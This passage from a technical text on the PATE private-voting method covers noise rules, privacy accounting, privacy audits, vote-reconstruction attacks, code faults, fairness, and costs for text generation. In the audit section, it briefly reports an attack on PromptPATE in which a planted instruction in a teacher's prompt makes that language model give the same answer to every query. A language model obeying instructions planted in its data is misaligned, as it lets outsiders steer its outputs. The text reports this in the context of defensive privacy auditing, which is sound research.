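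The experiments fit this pattern. Papernot and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise using 1,000 teachers on Glyph, the set of printed characters from the previous section, which has 150 classes. At any given accuracy, Gaussian noise gave a stronger privacy guarantee. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a family of noise distributions that includes both kinds on the original MNIST and SVHN votes, taking 10,000 vote histograms from each dataset. Both datasets have ten classes. At equal privacy, Laplace and Gaussian noise gave nearly the same label accuracy.

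Their comparison used worst-case privacy bounds, which don't tighten when teachers agree, so it leaves out part of the advantage that Papernot and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise. Still, on a task with few classes, the choice of noise seems to matter little for accuracy.

### Declining to answer

Near ties are expensive, and the labels they produce are often wrong. An operator would do well to skip them, but the decision to skip a query depends on the votes and can itself leak information. Papernot and colleagues therefore add noise to that decision too. Their rule, Confident-GNMax, has two steps for each query x:

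1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count. If the result is below a threshold T, return no label.
2. Otherwise, run GNMax with a smaller standard deviation, σ₂, and return the winner.

One record can change the highest count by at most 1, so the test adds λ/(2σ₁²) to the privacy loss for every query. The vote adds at most λ/σ₂², and less if the teachers agree, but only for queries that pass the test.

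For MNIST, T was 200, σ₁ was 150 and σ₂ was 40. At order 14, each test adds 0.0003 to the privacy loss, about one 28th of the most a vote can add. The student submitted 640 queries and got about 283 labels. The tests added about 0.2 in total. The labels added about 0.98, compared with 2.5 in the worst case.

With so much noise, the test separates good queries from bad ones only roughly. The neatly written 7, with 214 votes, passes only 54% of the time, while the image with the 118-to-117 split passes 29% of the time. Losing a good query does little harm, because unlabelled public images are easy to get.

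Papernot and colleagues recommend a threshold of 60–80% of the number of teachers, though their own experiments often use values outside this range. For SVHN, they set the threshold to 300 with 250 teachers, so even a unanimous vote passes only about 40% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues found that the sparse vector technique, a standard tool in differential privacy, did not seem to reduce the test's privacy loss, because a constant fraction of PATE's queries pass the threshold. With this technique, privacy loss comes mainly from the queries that pass.

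### Asking the student first

Confident-GNMax can still spend privacy on labels that the student already knows. A second rule, Interactive-GNMax, compares the teachers' votes with the student's predictions. Let M be the number of teachers and p_j(x) the probability that the student gives to class j. The operator tests whether

$$\max_j\bigl\{n_j(x)-M\,p_j(x)\bigr\}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_1^2)\ge T.$$

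If the teachers' votes show that they disagree with the student, the operator runs GNMax to provide a label. Otherwise, the student keeps its own prediction as the label if it is confident, and the query gets no label if it is not.

Suppose 4,800 of 5,000 teachers vote that an image shows the letter e, T is 3,500 and σ₁ is 2,000. If the student assigns e a probability of 95%, the difference is 50 votes, and the query passes about 4% of the time. If the student assigns e a probability of 10%, the difference is 4,300 votes, and the query passes about 66% of the time.

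The privacy losses are the same as for Confident-GNMax. The student learned only from differentially private labels, so its predictions count as public and do not add to the sensitivity of the test. Reinforcing the student's own prediction adds no privacy loss because that step does not use the votes again. Since the comparison with the teachers comes first, a student that is confidently wrong will usually fail to match them and be corrected before it can reinforce its mistake.

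A new student has no useful predictions to compare, so Papernot and colleagues start with Confident-GNMax and switch to the interactive rule later.

### The 2018 results

Glyph was a much harder test than MNIST. Its symbols come from over 500,000 computer fonts. Some classes are five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the images have the wrong label. Papernot and colleagues used 5,000 teachers for the results below. The student had 100,000 unlabelled images, and the test set had another 400,000.

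The Glyph student was trained with virtual adversarial training, which uses unlabelled images by teaching a model to keep the same prediction when an image changes slightly. This worked better on Glyph than the adversarial networks of 2016.

The table compares the new rules with the original Laplace vote. The ε values are for δ = 10⁻⁵ on MNIST and Adult, 10⁻⁶ on SVHN and 10⁻⁸ on Glyph.

| Data | Rule | Labels | ε | Student | Without privacy |
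|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
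| Glyph | Interactive, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

On every dataset, Confident-GNMax gave the student more labels and better accuracy at a lower ε. On Glyph it provided more than twice as many labels as the Laplace vote for less than half the ε. (The running text of the paper gives 73.5% at ε = 1.02 for this student, but a later table in the same paper puts ε at 2.07, close to the figure here.)

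The interactive student reached slightly lower accuracy at a much lower ε. In the first round, Confident-GNMax answered about 3,400 of 6,000 queries at ε ≈ 0.59. A second round of 10,000 more queries, under the interactive rule, brought the total ε to 0.837. The threshold tests used between a third and a half of the privacy budget in these experiments.

The best Glyph student is still almost seven points behind the model trained without privacy. Papernot and colleagues suspect that uneven classes and wrong labels cause this gap. It takes many queries to collect enough examples of rare symbols, and even a model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77%. The teachers also tend to disagree about unusual images, so labeling those images uses more of the privacy budget, and the labels are likely to be withheld.

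Withholding labels can also help the student. In some experiments, a student trained on private labels almost always did better than one trained on the same number of labels without privacy. The private labels had passed the threshold test, so they were more often correct.

### When the privacy cost is a secret

A data-dependent ε is calculated from the private votes, so publishing it can leak information. An attacker who knows every record except Alice's could calculate ε with and without her record and see which value matches the published one. The 2016 paper says that such values should not be revealed, but reports them anyway to show how well the method works. It estimates that a safe release would need noise of scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN.

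Adding noise to ε is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to decide how much to add. Alice's teacher may vote on every query, so changing her record can change the privacy loss from every label. Enough noise to cover the largest possible change in ε could be much larger than ε itself. The local sensitivity, which is the most that ε could change if one record in the actual dataset changed, is usually far smaller. But it also depends on the data and may differ sharply between neighbouring datasets, so the amount of noise could itself reveal information about Alice.

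Nissim and colleagues solved this problem with smooth sensitivity, in the same paper that introduced sample-and-aggregate. Their method looks at the local sensitivity LS of datasets at every distance d from the real one, but gives less weight to those further away:

$$SS_\beta(D)=\max_{d\ge0}\;e^{-\beta d}\max_{D':\,\mathrm{dist}(D,D')\le d}LS(D').$$

The smooth sensitivity changes by a factor of at most e^β between neighbouring datasets, so the amount of noise reveals little. For the neatly written 7, 99 teachers would have to switch their votes from 7 to 1 to produce a tie. With β = 0.0329, the value used for MNIST, a sensitivity found at that distance is scaled down to about 4% of its size. The smooth sensitivity is therefore low when most votes are clear.

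For MNIST it came to 0.0618, which Papernot and colleagues multiplied by 6.23 to get the standard deviation of the noise, 0.385. Publishing the noisy figure also releases information from the private data, which adds 0.52 to the privacy cost. The table shows the privacy costs before and after this step. Some of the "before" figures differ slightly from those given earlier because they are averages over the randomness in the queries and threshold tests.

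| Data | ε before | ε after, with the standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 ± 0.385 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 ± 0.350 |
| Adult | 1.68 | 2.09 ± 0.263 |
| Glyph, Confident | 2.07 | 2.29 ± 0.152 |
| Glyph, Interactive | 0.837 | 1.00 ± 0.081 |

*A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023), a survey, notes that only figures that include this extra step can be compared with those from methods whose privacy loss does not depend on the data. This caveat applies to many comparisons between PATE and DP-SGD.

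Even the safe figures are somewhat optimistic. Papernot and colleagues chose some of the settings, including the amount of noise, by searching for the best values with full access to the private data. That search adds privacy loss that the table doesn't include. They suggest rules of thumb for avoiding the search, such as setting β to 0.4/λ.

### From a safe figure to a real guarantee

Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023) point out in *Generalized PTR* that smooth sensitivity makes the ε figure safe to publish but does not make the labels differentially private at that ε. The guarantee has to hold on every possible dataset, and the same procedure would lose much more privacy on one where the teachers mostly disagree. The noise added to the figure can also push it below the true privacy loss.

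Their solution is to set a privacy budget before training the student. The operator has the teachers label the public inputs by GNMax and calculates the data-dependent privacy loss. The operator then adds noise and a safety margin large enough that the result is almost certainly an overestimate. The margin depends on the smooth sensitivity, which is also private. But the logarithm of the smooth sensitivity changes by at most β between neighbouring datasets, so the operator can safely release a noisy upper limit on it. The operator releases the student if the final figure is within the budget, and otherwise releases nothing. This procedure satisfies ordinary differential privacy, with an ε equal to the budget plus the privacy loss from the test.

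The drawback is that the operator may train hundreds of teachers and end up with no student to release.

Redberg and colleagues tested this method on MNIST with 400 teachers and 200 labels. When they chose images on which the teachers agreed, the total privacy loss was between the raw data-dependent figure and the worst-case one. When the teachers disagreed on the chosen images, the method did well only with little noise, and the worst-case calculation was better with more noise.

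Adding more noise to the votes does not always lower the data-dependent privacy loss. More noise hides each vote better, but it also raises q, the probability that the leading answer loses.

### Tighter accounting

Rényi accounting is convenient but overestimates the privacy loss. Rinberg and colleagues use a numerical method, the PRV accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss across releases and converts it to ε only at the end. In their DP-SGD experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy at ε = 1 was 63.5% with the numerical method and 60.3% with Rényi accounting, but there was no gain at ε = 3.

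For Gaussian noise there is even an exact formula. Suppose the operator runs Q threshold tests and answers A queries. In the worst case, with no credit for agreement, the smallest possible δ for a given ε is

$$\delta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right),\qquad \mu^2=\frac{Q}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{2A}{\sigma_2^2},$$

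where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z, and the noisy counts themselves are treated as public.

For the 640 tests and 286 labels of the MNIST student, exact worst-case accounting gives ε ≈ 2.5, compared with 3.2 by Rényi accounting. The data-dependent figure was 2.0 before the extra noise and about 2.5 after it. Exact worst-case accounting would therefore have done about as well as the publishable data-dependent figure, with a much simpler analysis and a guarantee that holds for every dataset.

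For Glyph, by contrast, the exact worst-case ε for 12,000 tests and 10,762 labels is about 9.0, while the publishable data-dependent figure is 2.29. The 5,000 Glyph teachers can produce a lead of 50 times σ₂, compared with only about six times σ₂ for the 250 MNIST teachers. Accounting for agreement therefore lowers the ε bound most when the ensemble is large compared with the noise.

The worst-case formula covers the release of all the noisy counts, although the operator releases only the winner. Two papers from 2024 analyse the release of the winner directly. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (Lebensold, Precup and Balle, 2024) shows that a Gaussian vote can satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 if the counts have a fixed range. The bound gets worse as the range grows, and PATE usually needs a large ensemble, which makes the range wide. The bound improves on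 earlier ones mainly when there is little data and the privacy requirement is strict.

*Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) bounds δ directly for each ε, without going through Rényi divergence. However, its bound for a series of k choices among m candidates includes a factor of m^k. For 100 labels and ten classes, that factor is 10^100, so the result is better suited to a few choices than to labeling a student's whole training set.

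Auditors of private prediction have also calculated the Rényi privacy loss of a particular vote exactly, instead of bounding it through q.

All these methods assign the same privacy loss to every record. *Individualized PATE* (2022) calculates it separately for people with different privacy needs. In one variant, the teachers' votes have different weights. A teacher with half the usual weight can change each vote count by at most half a vote, and under Gaussian noise the worst-case Rényi privacy loss for its records falls to a quarter. In another variant, teachers with more sensitive records take part in only some of the votes.

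## What can still leak, and who loses accuracy?

PATE's theorem limits how much a fixed number of released labels can depend on any one training record. It does not guarantee other things people may expect of a "private" system: that the votes stay secret, that the person described in a query is also protected, that the code matches the proof, that someone with twenty records is as safe as someone with one, or that the noise affects everyone's predictions equally.

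### Measuring leakage by attack

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on the privacy loss, and an audit gives a lower limit by attacking the system. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the code is wrong. If it is far below, either the proof's limit is looser than necessary or the attack is weak.

In 2024, Chadha and colleagues published the first framework for auditing private prediction and applied it to PATE, CaPC, PromptPATE and Private-kNN. In CaPC, each organisation trains one teacher on its own data. In PromptPATE, each teacher is a language model with a private example in its prompt. In Private-kNN, each record acts as a teacher. The operator draws a random 20% of the records, finds the 200 closest to the query, and counts their labels as votes.

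The attackers try to tell from the released labels which of two datasets the system is using, when the datasets differ in one record. Chadha and colleagues tested three attackers:

- One uses an ordinary extra record and asks about that same record over and over.
- One also repeats a single query, but plants a record with a wrong label.
- One plants a harmful record but sees only the answers to ordinary queries. Someone who tampers with PATE's training data and later studies the student is in this position.

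With ten classes, 1,000 answers can come out in 10^1,000 ways, which is far too many to compare directly. Chadha and colleagues therefore attack each query separately and add up the losses in Rényi differential privacy, where addition is exact. For each query, the attacker picks a set of labels. Suppose the released label falls in that set with probability p₁ on one dataset and p₂ on the other. The Rényi divergence of order λ is then at least

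$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\left[p_1^{\lambda}p_2^{1-\lambda}+(1-p_1)^{\lambda}(1-p_2)^{1-\lambda}\right].$$

For a single query, p₁ and p₂ are so close that telling them apart takes roughly 100 million trials. Nobody can train 250 teachers that many times. For PATE and CaPC, Chadha and colleagues instead trained a limited number of teachers, estimated how often a teacher picks each class with and without the extra record, and simulated the votes from those frequencies.

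They also calculated the exact privacy loss for particular votes. If class i has n_i votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, class c wins with probability

$$\Pr[c]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac1\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-n_c}{\sigma}\right)\prod_{i\ne c}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-n_i}{\sigma}\right)dx,$$

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian. The integral runs over every value x that the noisy count for c could take, and the product is the chance that all the other noisy counts are lower. Doing this for two neighbouring vote histograms gives both output distributions, and therefore the exact divergence.

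Suppose 250 teachers split evenly on a yes-or-no question and σ is 40. If Alice's teacher switches from no to yes, the chance of releasing a yes rises from 50% to 51.4%. At order 14, the exact loss is about 0.0055, while the worst-case formula gives 0.00875. If an attacker repeats the question 1,000 times, the exact calculation gives ε ≈ 5.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 6.5 for the worst-case formula.

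In the audit, the exact loss was also lower than PATE's data-dependent bound in every case. But an operator cannot use the lower figure as a guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover all possible pairs of neighbouring histograms, and Chadha and colleagues know of no practical way to check them all.

The measured leakage depended mostly on how easily one record could control a teacher. With ordinary queries, PATE leaked a negligible amount over 1,000 answers on three image datasets, CaPC leaked more, and PromptPATE leaked the most. Each PromptPATE teacher had only one example in its prompt, so an attacker could replace that example with an instruction to give the same answer to every query, changing the teacher's vote on many queries at once. A mislabelled image in PATE has less influence on its teacher because there are about 250 other images in the same part of the data. The random split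 also changes which images those are, though PATE's proof doesn't account for that randomness.

Attackers who could repeat a query learned much more. Against PromptPATE, they came close to the exact limit. An operator can reduce this leakage by storing the first answer to each query and returning it every time.

Negligible measured leakage does not prove that PATE is safe against better attacks. Chadha and colleagues tried to design more damaging images, but these worked no better than ordinary mislabelled ones. A stronger attacker did make a large difference against Private-kNN, which compares records by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). On text, leakage doubled when the attacker could plant any embedding instead of one from a real record.

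*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a newer audit of language models with private examples in their prompts. In half the trials, the auditor replaces one private example with a canary, a distinctive text such as a string of random hexadecimal characters. The auditor then asks the model for one answer if the canary is in the prompt and a different answer if it is not. With noisy voting, only one of the prompts contains the canary, so a successful attack changes one vote.

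Let TPR be the share of trials with a canary that the auditor identifies correctly, and FPR the share of trials without one that the auditor wrongly flags. The estimated lower limit on ε is

$$\max\left\{\log\frac{TPR}{FPR},\;\log\frac{1-FPR}{1-TPR}\right\}.$$

An auditor who is right 75% of the time in both cases measures leakage of ln 3, or about 1.1. Choi and colleagues found that measured leakage rose with the stated ε, as expected. They conclude that existing methods, including defences with no formal guarantee, either leak the sensitive text completely or do badly at the task. Their auditor sees more than an ordinary user would, because it reads the output straight after the noisy aggregation.

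### Recovering the votes

PATE keeps the vote counts secret, but the released labels give them away if someone can ask the same question many times. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, recover the counts in three steps:

1. Send the same input repeatedly and record how often each label comes back.
2. Search for the vote counts that would produce those frequencies, using the integral above.
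3. Add the same number to every count so that the total equals the number of teachers. This step is needed because the frequencies depend only on the differences between counts.

They tested the attack on votes that Papernot and colleagues had published for 250 teachers, with σ = 40. The attacker stayed within the privacy budgets of the 2018 students, 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the recovered histograms had 11% of the votes in the wrong place on MNIST and 5% on SVHN. With 10,000 queries, the error was often as low as 3%, though the privacy loss then ranged from about 1 to 12.

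More noise helped the attacker, whose error in estimating the vote counts fell as σ rose from 40 to 100. Without noise, repeating a query reveals only the leading class, because it wins every time. Noise lets other classes win sometimes, and how often they win reveals their vote counts. In a separate test on one histogram, the error began to rise again at very high noise, because every class then wins about equally often.

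The vote counts can reveal facts about the person described in the query. Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers to predict income from the Adult census data, after removing the columns on education. They guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed. PhD holders make up about 1% of the data, so each teacher sees few of them and the teachers disagree about them more often. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of these guesses were correct.

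The same rule would be right only about 3% of the time in the full population, where 1% of people hold PhDs. That triples the odds of a correct guess but identifies hardly anyone. Wang and colleagues expect that attackers could do better by looking for vote patterns typical of a group.

None of this breaks differential privacy for the training data. The person in the query doesn't have to be in the training data, and removing any one training record would barely change the teachers' votes. As with Alice the smoker, the observer learns from a general pattern. The recovered histogram is post-processing of the released labels, so the original privacy bound still covers it. An estimate that misplaces a dozen votes cannot reliably show how one teacher voted.

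Storing answers would stop the simple version of the attack, but an attacker could get around this by changing the input slightly each time. Storing answers is also impossible when the operator cannot see the queries, as in systems that encrypt them. A query limit would have to be very low to stop the attack, which needs no more queries than an ordinary student does. Publishing only a student prevents the attack because outsiders cannot query the teachers.

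Wang (2024), in a master's thesis with the same title, adds that the attack becomes much stronger when the attacker controls some of the teachers, which could happen when outside organisations supply them.

### When the code does not match the proof

PATE-GAN, published in 2019, adapts PATE to produce artificial records. A generator produces the records, and teachers trained on separate parts of the private data vote on whether each record looks real or fake. A student learns from the noisy votes, and the generator learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. The generator never uses the private data directly, and the method needs no public inputs.

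Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, audited six public versions of the code, three by members of the original team. They set ε to 1, trained 24,000 models, and let the attacker see only the artificial records. In one test, the private data were four identical rows, (0, 0, 0), and the attacker had to tell whether a fifth row, (1, 1, 1), was also present. In the other, the data were real medical records of 858 people, and the target was the person whose record was easiest to detect.

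All six versions leaked far more than ε = 1 in both tests. With the number of trials used, even a perfect attacker could have shown an ε of only about 4.7, so the true leakage may be higher still. Ganev and colleagues found 19 privacy faults in the code:

| Fault | Versions affected |
|---|---|
| Teachers do not get separate parts of the data | 4 |
| The code reads column ranges from the private data without noise | 4 |
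| Errors in the privacy accounting | 3 |
| Wrong type or amount of noise | 3 |
| No teachers at all, only one model that sees all the data | 2 |
| Errors in how δ enters the noise calculation | 2 |
| The code copies the exact label counts from the private data | 1 |

Some of these are ordinary programming mistakes. In one version, an indexing error gave every teacher the same part of the data. Another version tried to raise a number to a power with `^`, which is Python's bitwise XOR operator.

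Two versions had an accounting error that overstated ε about sixfold, which should have made them stop early and leak less, but they still leaked too much. Ganev and colleagues suggest the cause may be PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis, which differs from PATE's by a factor of 2, uses inconsistent notation for the amount of noise, and omits the condition for applying the data-dependent bound.

The faults also affect claims about accuracy. Across four datasets, the six versions fell 25–77% short of the published performance, measured by how far classifiers trained on the artificial data beat random guessing. The oldest version fell 25% short without the exact label counts, but only 3% short when it could copy them. So the published accuracy may have depended on an uncounted privacy leak.

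Ganev and colleagues reported the faults in June 2024. By February 2025, nobody had fixed any of them, although two of the affected software libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### One record or one person?

Correct code can still protect the wrong thing. Someone whose records are in m parts of the data can change m votes, and with Gaussian noise the worst-case Rényi loss for that person is m² times as large as for one vote:

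$$\frac{m^2\lambda}{\sigma^2}.$$

The table shows what this means for a student that buys 100 labels with σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Parts that contain the person's records | Worst-case ε for that person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 59 |

Keeping all of each person's records with one teacher guarantees everyone ε = 1.8. If the records are split at random, the operator could still report the same ε, but it would not be guaranteed for everyone.

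Splitting the data by person requires knowing which records belong to whom. When each hospital trains its own teacher, a patient treated at three hospitals can influence three votes, and the hospitals may have no legal way to find out that they share a patient.

The same arithmetic can be used deliberately to give records different levels of privacy. Ordinary PATE has to set ε for the person who wants the most privacy. *Individualized PATE* lets records with larger privacy budgets have more influence, either by weighting the teachers' votes or by copying those records to several teachers. A record with three times the budget goes to three teachers, which makes its Rényi loss nine times as large and roughly triples its ε.

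In one experiment, 34% of the records had a budget of ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. Ordinary PATE could label about 365 MNIST images before reaching ε = 1. Copying records raised the number to 1,333 and weighting votes raised it to 1,312, with almost no change in label accuracy. On SVHN, the number rose from 90 to about 400.

*Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) offers individual privacy budgets through private training instead, and reports 74–75% accuracy on SVHN against 63–66% for PATE. On MNIST, PATE was about one percentage point more accurate. However, the PATE figures are identical to the teacher-label accuracies in *Individualized PATE*, so they may not measure the trained student's accuracy.

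Few people could choose a sensible ε. *Individualized PATE* suggests that they choose high, average or low privacy after hearing about the risks, and that a regulator or ethics committee set the ε for each level. But if people who ask for high privacy have something in common, such as a stigmatised illness, the student will learn less from them and may be less accurate for them.

### Who loses accuracy

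Noise does most damage where the teachers disagree, and they tend to disagree about unusual cases. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, measure how much extra error the noise causes for each group and define unfairness as the largest difference between groups. Their analysis starts from the chance that noise changes the winning label. With two classes and a lead of Δ votes, this is

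$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

One experiment on credit-card data used 150 teachers and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 50 to each vote count. This noise would overturn a unanimous vote 1.7% of the time and an 85-to-65 vote about 39% of the time.

Next they work out how far the wrong labels can shift the student. For logistic regression, the average distance between the parameters of a student trained on noisy votes and one trained on noise-free votes is at most

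$$\frac{1}{mr}\sum_x p_x\,\lVert x\rVert .$$

Here m is the number of inputs the student learns from, r is the strength of a penalty that keeps its parameters small, p_x is the chance that noise changes the label of input x, and ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. Even a group that is not small can therefore lose accuracy if many of its members are borderline cases or its inputs contain large values. The proof covers only simple models and gives an upper limit, but Tran and Fioretto found the same pattern with neural networks on four tabular datasets and a set of face photographs.

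Adding teachers makes the noise less likely to change the winner, which narrows the accuracy gap between groups. But it also leaves each teacher with fewer examples of anything rare. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) cut the 8s in the MNIST training data to 500, compared with 5,000 of every other digit. With 250 teachers, each got an average of two 8s, and accuracy on 8s was close to zero. Ten teachers gave the best results, although with so few votes, noise is more likely to change the winner.

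With 50 teachers, PATE was still about twice as accurate on 8s as DP-SGD at the same ε. Uniyal and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD's noise obscures the weak signal from rare examples at every training step, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise. On SVHN, where 8s were half as common as other digits, both methods were less than 5% accurate on them. PATE also used public images, as in the earlier comparison with DP-SGD.

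Ganev reports a similar result for image generators in *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021). The gaps between common and rare digits were much smaller with PATE-GAN than with a generator trained by DP-SGD. But stronger privacy made PATE-GAN's output less balanced and the DP-SGD generator's output more balanced.

Rules that withhold uncertain labels may add to the problem. With the 2018 settings for MNIST, a near tie passes the threshold test about half as often as a clear vote, so a group that usually divides the teachers would get about half as many labels. Tran and Fioretto warn that this could create a new source of unfairness, but did not test it.

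Their own remedy is to give the student soft labels, which are the noisy vote shares for every class instead of only the winning class. The student can then learn from a vote of 85 to 65 that the case is uncertain, and a little noise changes the shares only slightly. In their experiments, this narrowed the gap between groups with no apparent loss of accuracy. The operator also does not need to know who belongs to which group. Other remedies, such as adjusting the number of teachers or the penalty r, require tuning on private data, which also weakens privacy.

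Soft labels lose no more privacy than ordinary PATE, as Tran and Fioretto state, but only under worst-case accounting. Data-dependent accounting gives ordinary PATE a smaller ε when votes are clear, because it releases only the winner. Soft labels give up that reduction, which for the Glyph student would mean an ε of about 9 instead of 2.3. They also give anyone who sees them a noisy copy of the vote histogram, which Wang and colleagues needed many queries to reconstruct.

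## Why is voting expensive for open-ended text?

In the classification tasks so far, the teachers chose from a short list of answers, only one of which was right. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, several of which may be equally good, and it chooses again for every token of its reply.

The obvious way to adapt PATE is to make each teacher a language model that has learned from its own part of the private data. For each token, every teacher draws a candidate from its next-token distribution, and the operator releases the winner of a noisy vote. The teachers then add the released token to their text and vote on the next one.

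### Split votes

Suppose 250 teachers are writing a clinic letter that begins "The patient reported", and ten next words are equally good. Each word gets about 25 votes. In general, r equally good continuations get about n/r of the n votes each, and which one gets the most is random. The votes can split this way even when no teacher is wrong and all of them have the same next-token distribution.

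*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with 10,000 teachers, each a copy of the same language model with a different prompt. Every prompt listed the same set of three-digit numbers, plus one number unique to that prompt, and asked the model to name one. The most popular answer got about 14% of the votes when the prompts shared 20 numbers, and about 3% when they shared 100. The votes would have been even more scattered if the model had been equally likely to name each number.

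They also tested ordinary text, splitting about 10,000 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots among 512 teachers and having the teachers compose new ones. After the opening "What does the word 'ch", no token got more than about 87 of the 512 votes (17%).

In the extreme case, n teachers sample their votes from the same uniform distribution over far more than n² options. Their votes will probably all differ, even though their predictions are identical.

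### Noise on 50,000 counts

GNMax, the Gaussian version of the noisy vote, adds noise with standard deviation σ to the count of every token, including the thousands that got no votes. The largest of ten noise draws averages about 1.5σ, but the largest of 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, averages about 4.25σ. A token with fewer than about 4.25σ votes will therefore often lose to one that no teacher chose.

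The effect grows slowly with the vocabulary. Google's Gemma has 256,128 tokens, about five times as many as a 50,000-token vocabulary, but the largest noise draw only rises to about 4.6σ. To win 99% of the time, a unanimous choice needs about 4.2σ votes among ten classes and 6.7σ among 50,000. The increase from ten classes to 50,000 alone therefore requires about 60% more teachers.

Mistakes do more harm in text generation than in classification. A mislabeled digit is one bad label among hundreds, but a random token from the vocabulary is usually nonsense, and the model generates every later token from text that includes it.

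*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) works through a related case, where the operator averages the teachers' next-token distributions and adds Gaussian noise to every probability. With σ = 0.2 and Gemma's vocabulary, the noise gives a wrong token the highest score at least 15% of the time, even if all the teachers are certain of the next token, so the chance of generating 30 tokens without an error is below 1%.

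### A charge for every token

The worst-case Rényi cost of one GNMax vote is λ/σ² at order λ, so T tokens cost Tλ/σ². Converting this to ordinary differential privacy with the best choice of λ gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{T}{\sigma^2}+2\sqrt{\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

For ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise must have a standard deviation σ of at least 2.6√T votes, where T is the number of tokens generated. That is 2.6 votes for a single token, about 37 for a 200-token passage, and about 1,165 for a thousand such passages. Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 10 reduces σ by about two thirds, and using the exact Gaussian formula from the section on accounting reduces it by about a sixth.

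By comparison, the MNIST student of 2018 needed only 286 labels, which is about the number of tokens in one and a half passages.

Only the tokens that the operator releases count towards T. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) warns that protecting images token by token would quickly exhaust the privacy budget, since a model may represent one image as hundreds of tokens. Voting avoids this problem for inputs because each teacher has only one vote per released token, however long the private record it reads.

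### How many teachers?

The three effects multiply. The table shows roughly how many teachers it takes for a suitable token to win 99% of the time at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and the votes split evenly among the suitable tokens.

| Output | σ | One suitable token | Ten suitable tokens | 100 suitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 200-token passage | 37 | 250 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
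| 1,000 such passages | 1,165 | 7,800 | 48,000 | 340,000 |

When ten tokens are suitable instead of one, the number of teachers needed rises sixfold rather than tenfold, because any of the ten will do. Even if the vote picks a suitable token 99% of the time, a 200-token passage would contain about two random tokens.

Real datasets are small by comparison. AG News, a standard collection of news articles, has 120,000 training examples, so each of 48,000 teachers would get two or three. Amin and colleagues also use a set of film queries with 1,561 examples.

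The noise grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so doubling the number of teachers allows four times as many tokens. Researchers have found better methods than a plain vote, but even with these methods, Ponomareva and colleagues expect about 1,000 private examples to yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. They recommend this kind of generation for quick prototypes and short texts.

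### Predictable tokens stay cheap

The table uses worst-case accounting. Data-dependent accounting gives a smaller privacy loss when teachers clearly agree, which happens often because much of any text is predictable. For example, almost every teacher will predict "America" after "the United States of".

The privacy loss from such a token depends on the size of the ensemble. If 250 teachers vote unanimously with σ = 37 and there are ten classes, the GNMax formula puts the chance of another answer winning at no more than 0.0008%, so the vote causes almost no privacy loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that limit rises to about 4%, and the data-dependent privacy bound is no lower than the worst-case bound. With 500 teachers and the same vocabulary, the limit is practically zero, and the vote again causes almost no privacy loss.

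An operator can also restrict the vote to the 100 most likely tokens under a public model. This brings the limit back down to about 0.009% with 250 teachers. However, Amin and colleagues point out that the output then cannot include words that are common in the private data but rare elsewhere.

When teachers agree only weakly, data-dependent accounting lowers the privacy loss bound little or not at all. Suppose 48,000 teachers vote with σ = 1,165, and the top two tokens get 40% and 30% of the votes. The lead is 4,800 votes, just short of the roughly 5,200 needed to lower the bound. If the shares are 50% and 30%, the lead is 9,600 votes and the token adds almost no privacy loss. With ten equally good tokens, the lead is typically a few dozen votes, and adding teachers hardly helps because the noisy winner remains unpredictable.

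Length would matter much less if every lead were wide. Cohen and colleagues cite a method that keeps releasing the leading token until too many votes have been close. If the leader is always ahead by a share η of the n teachers, the method can release m tokens when

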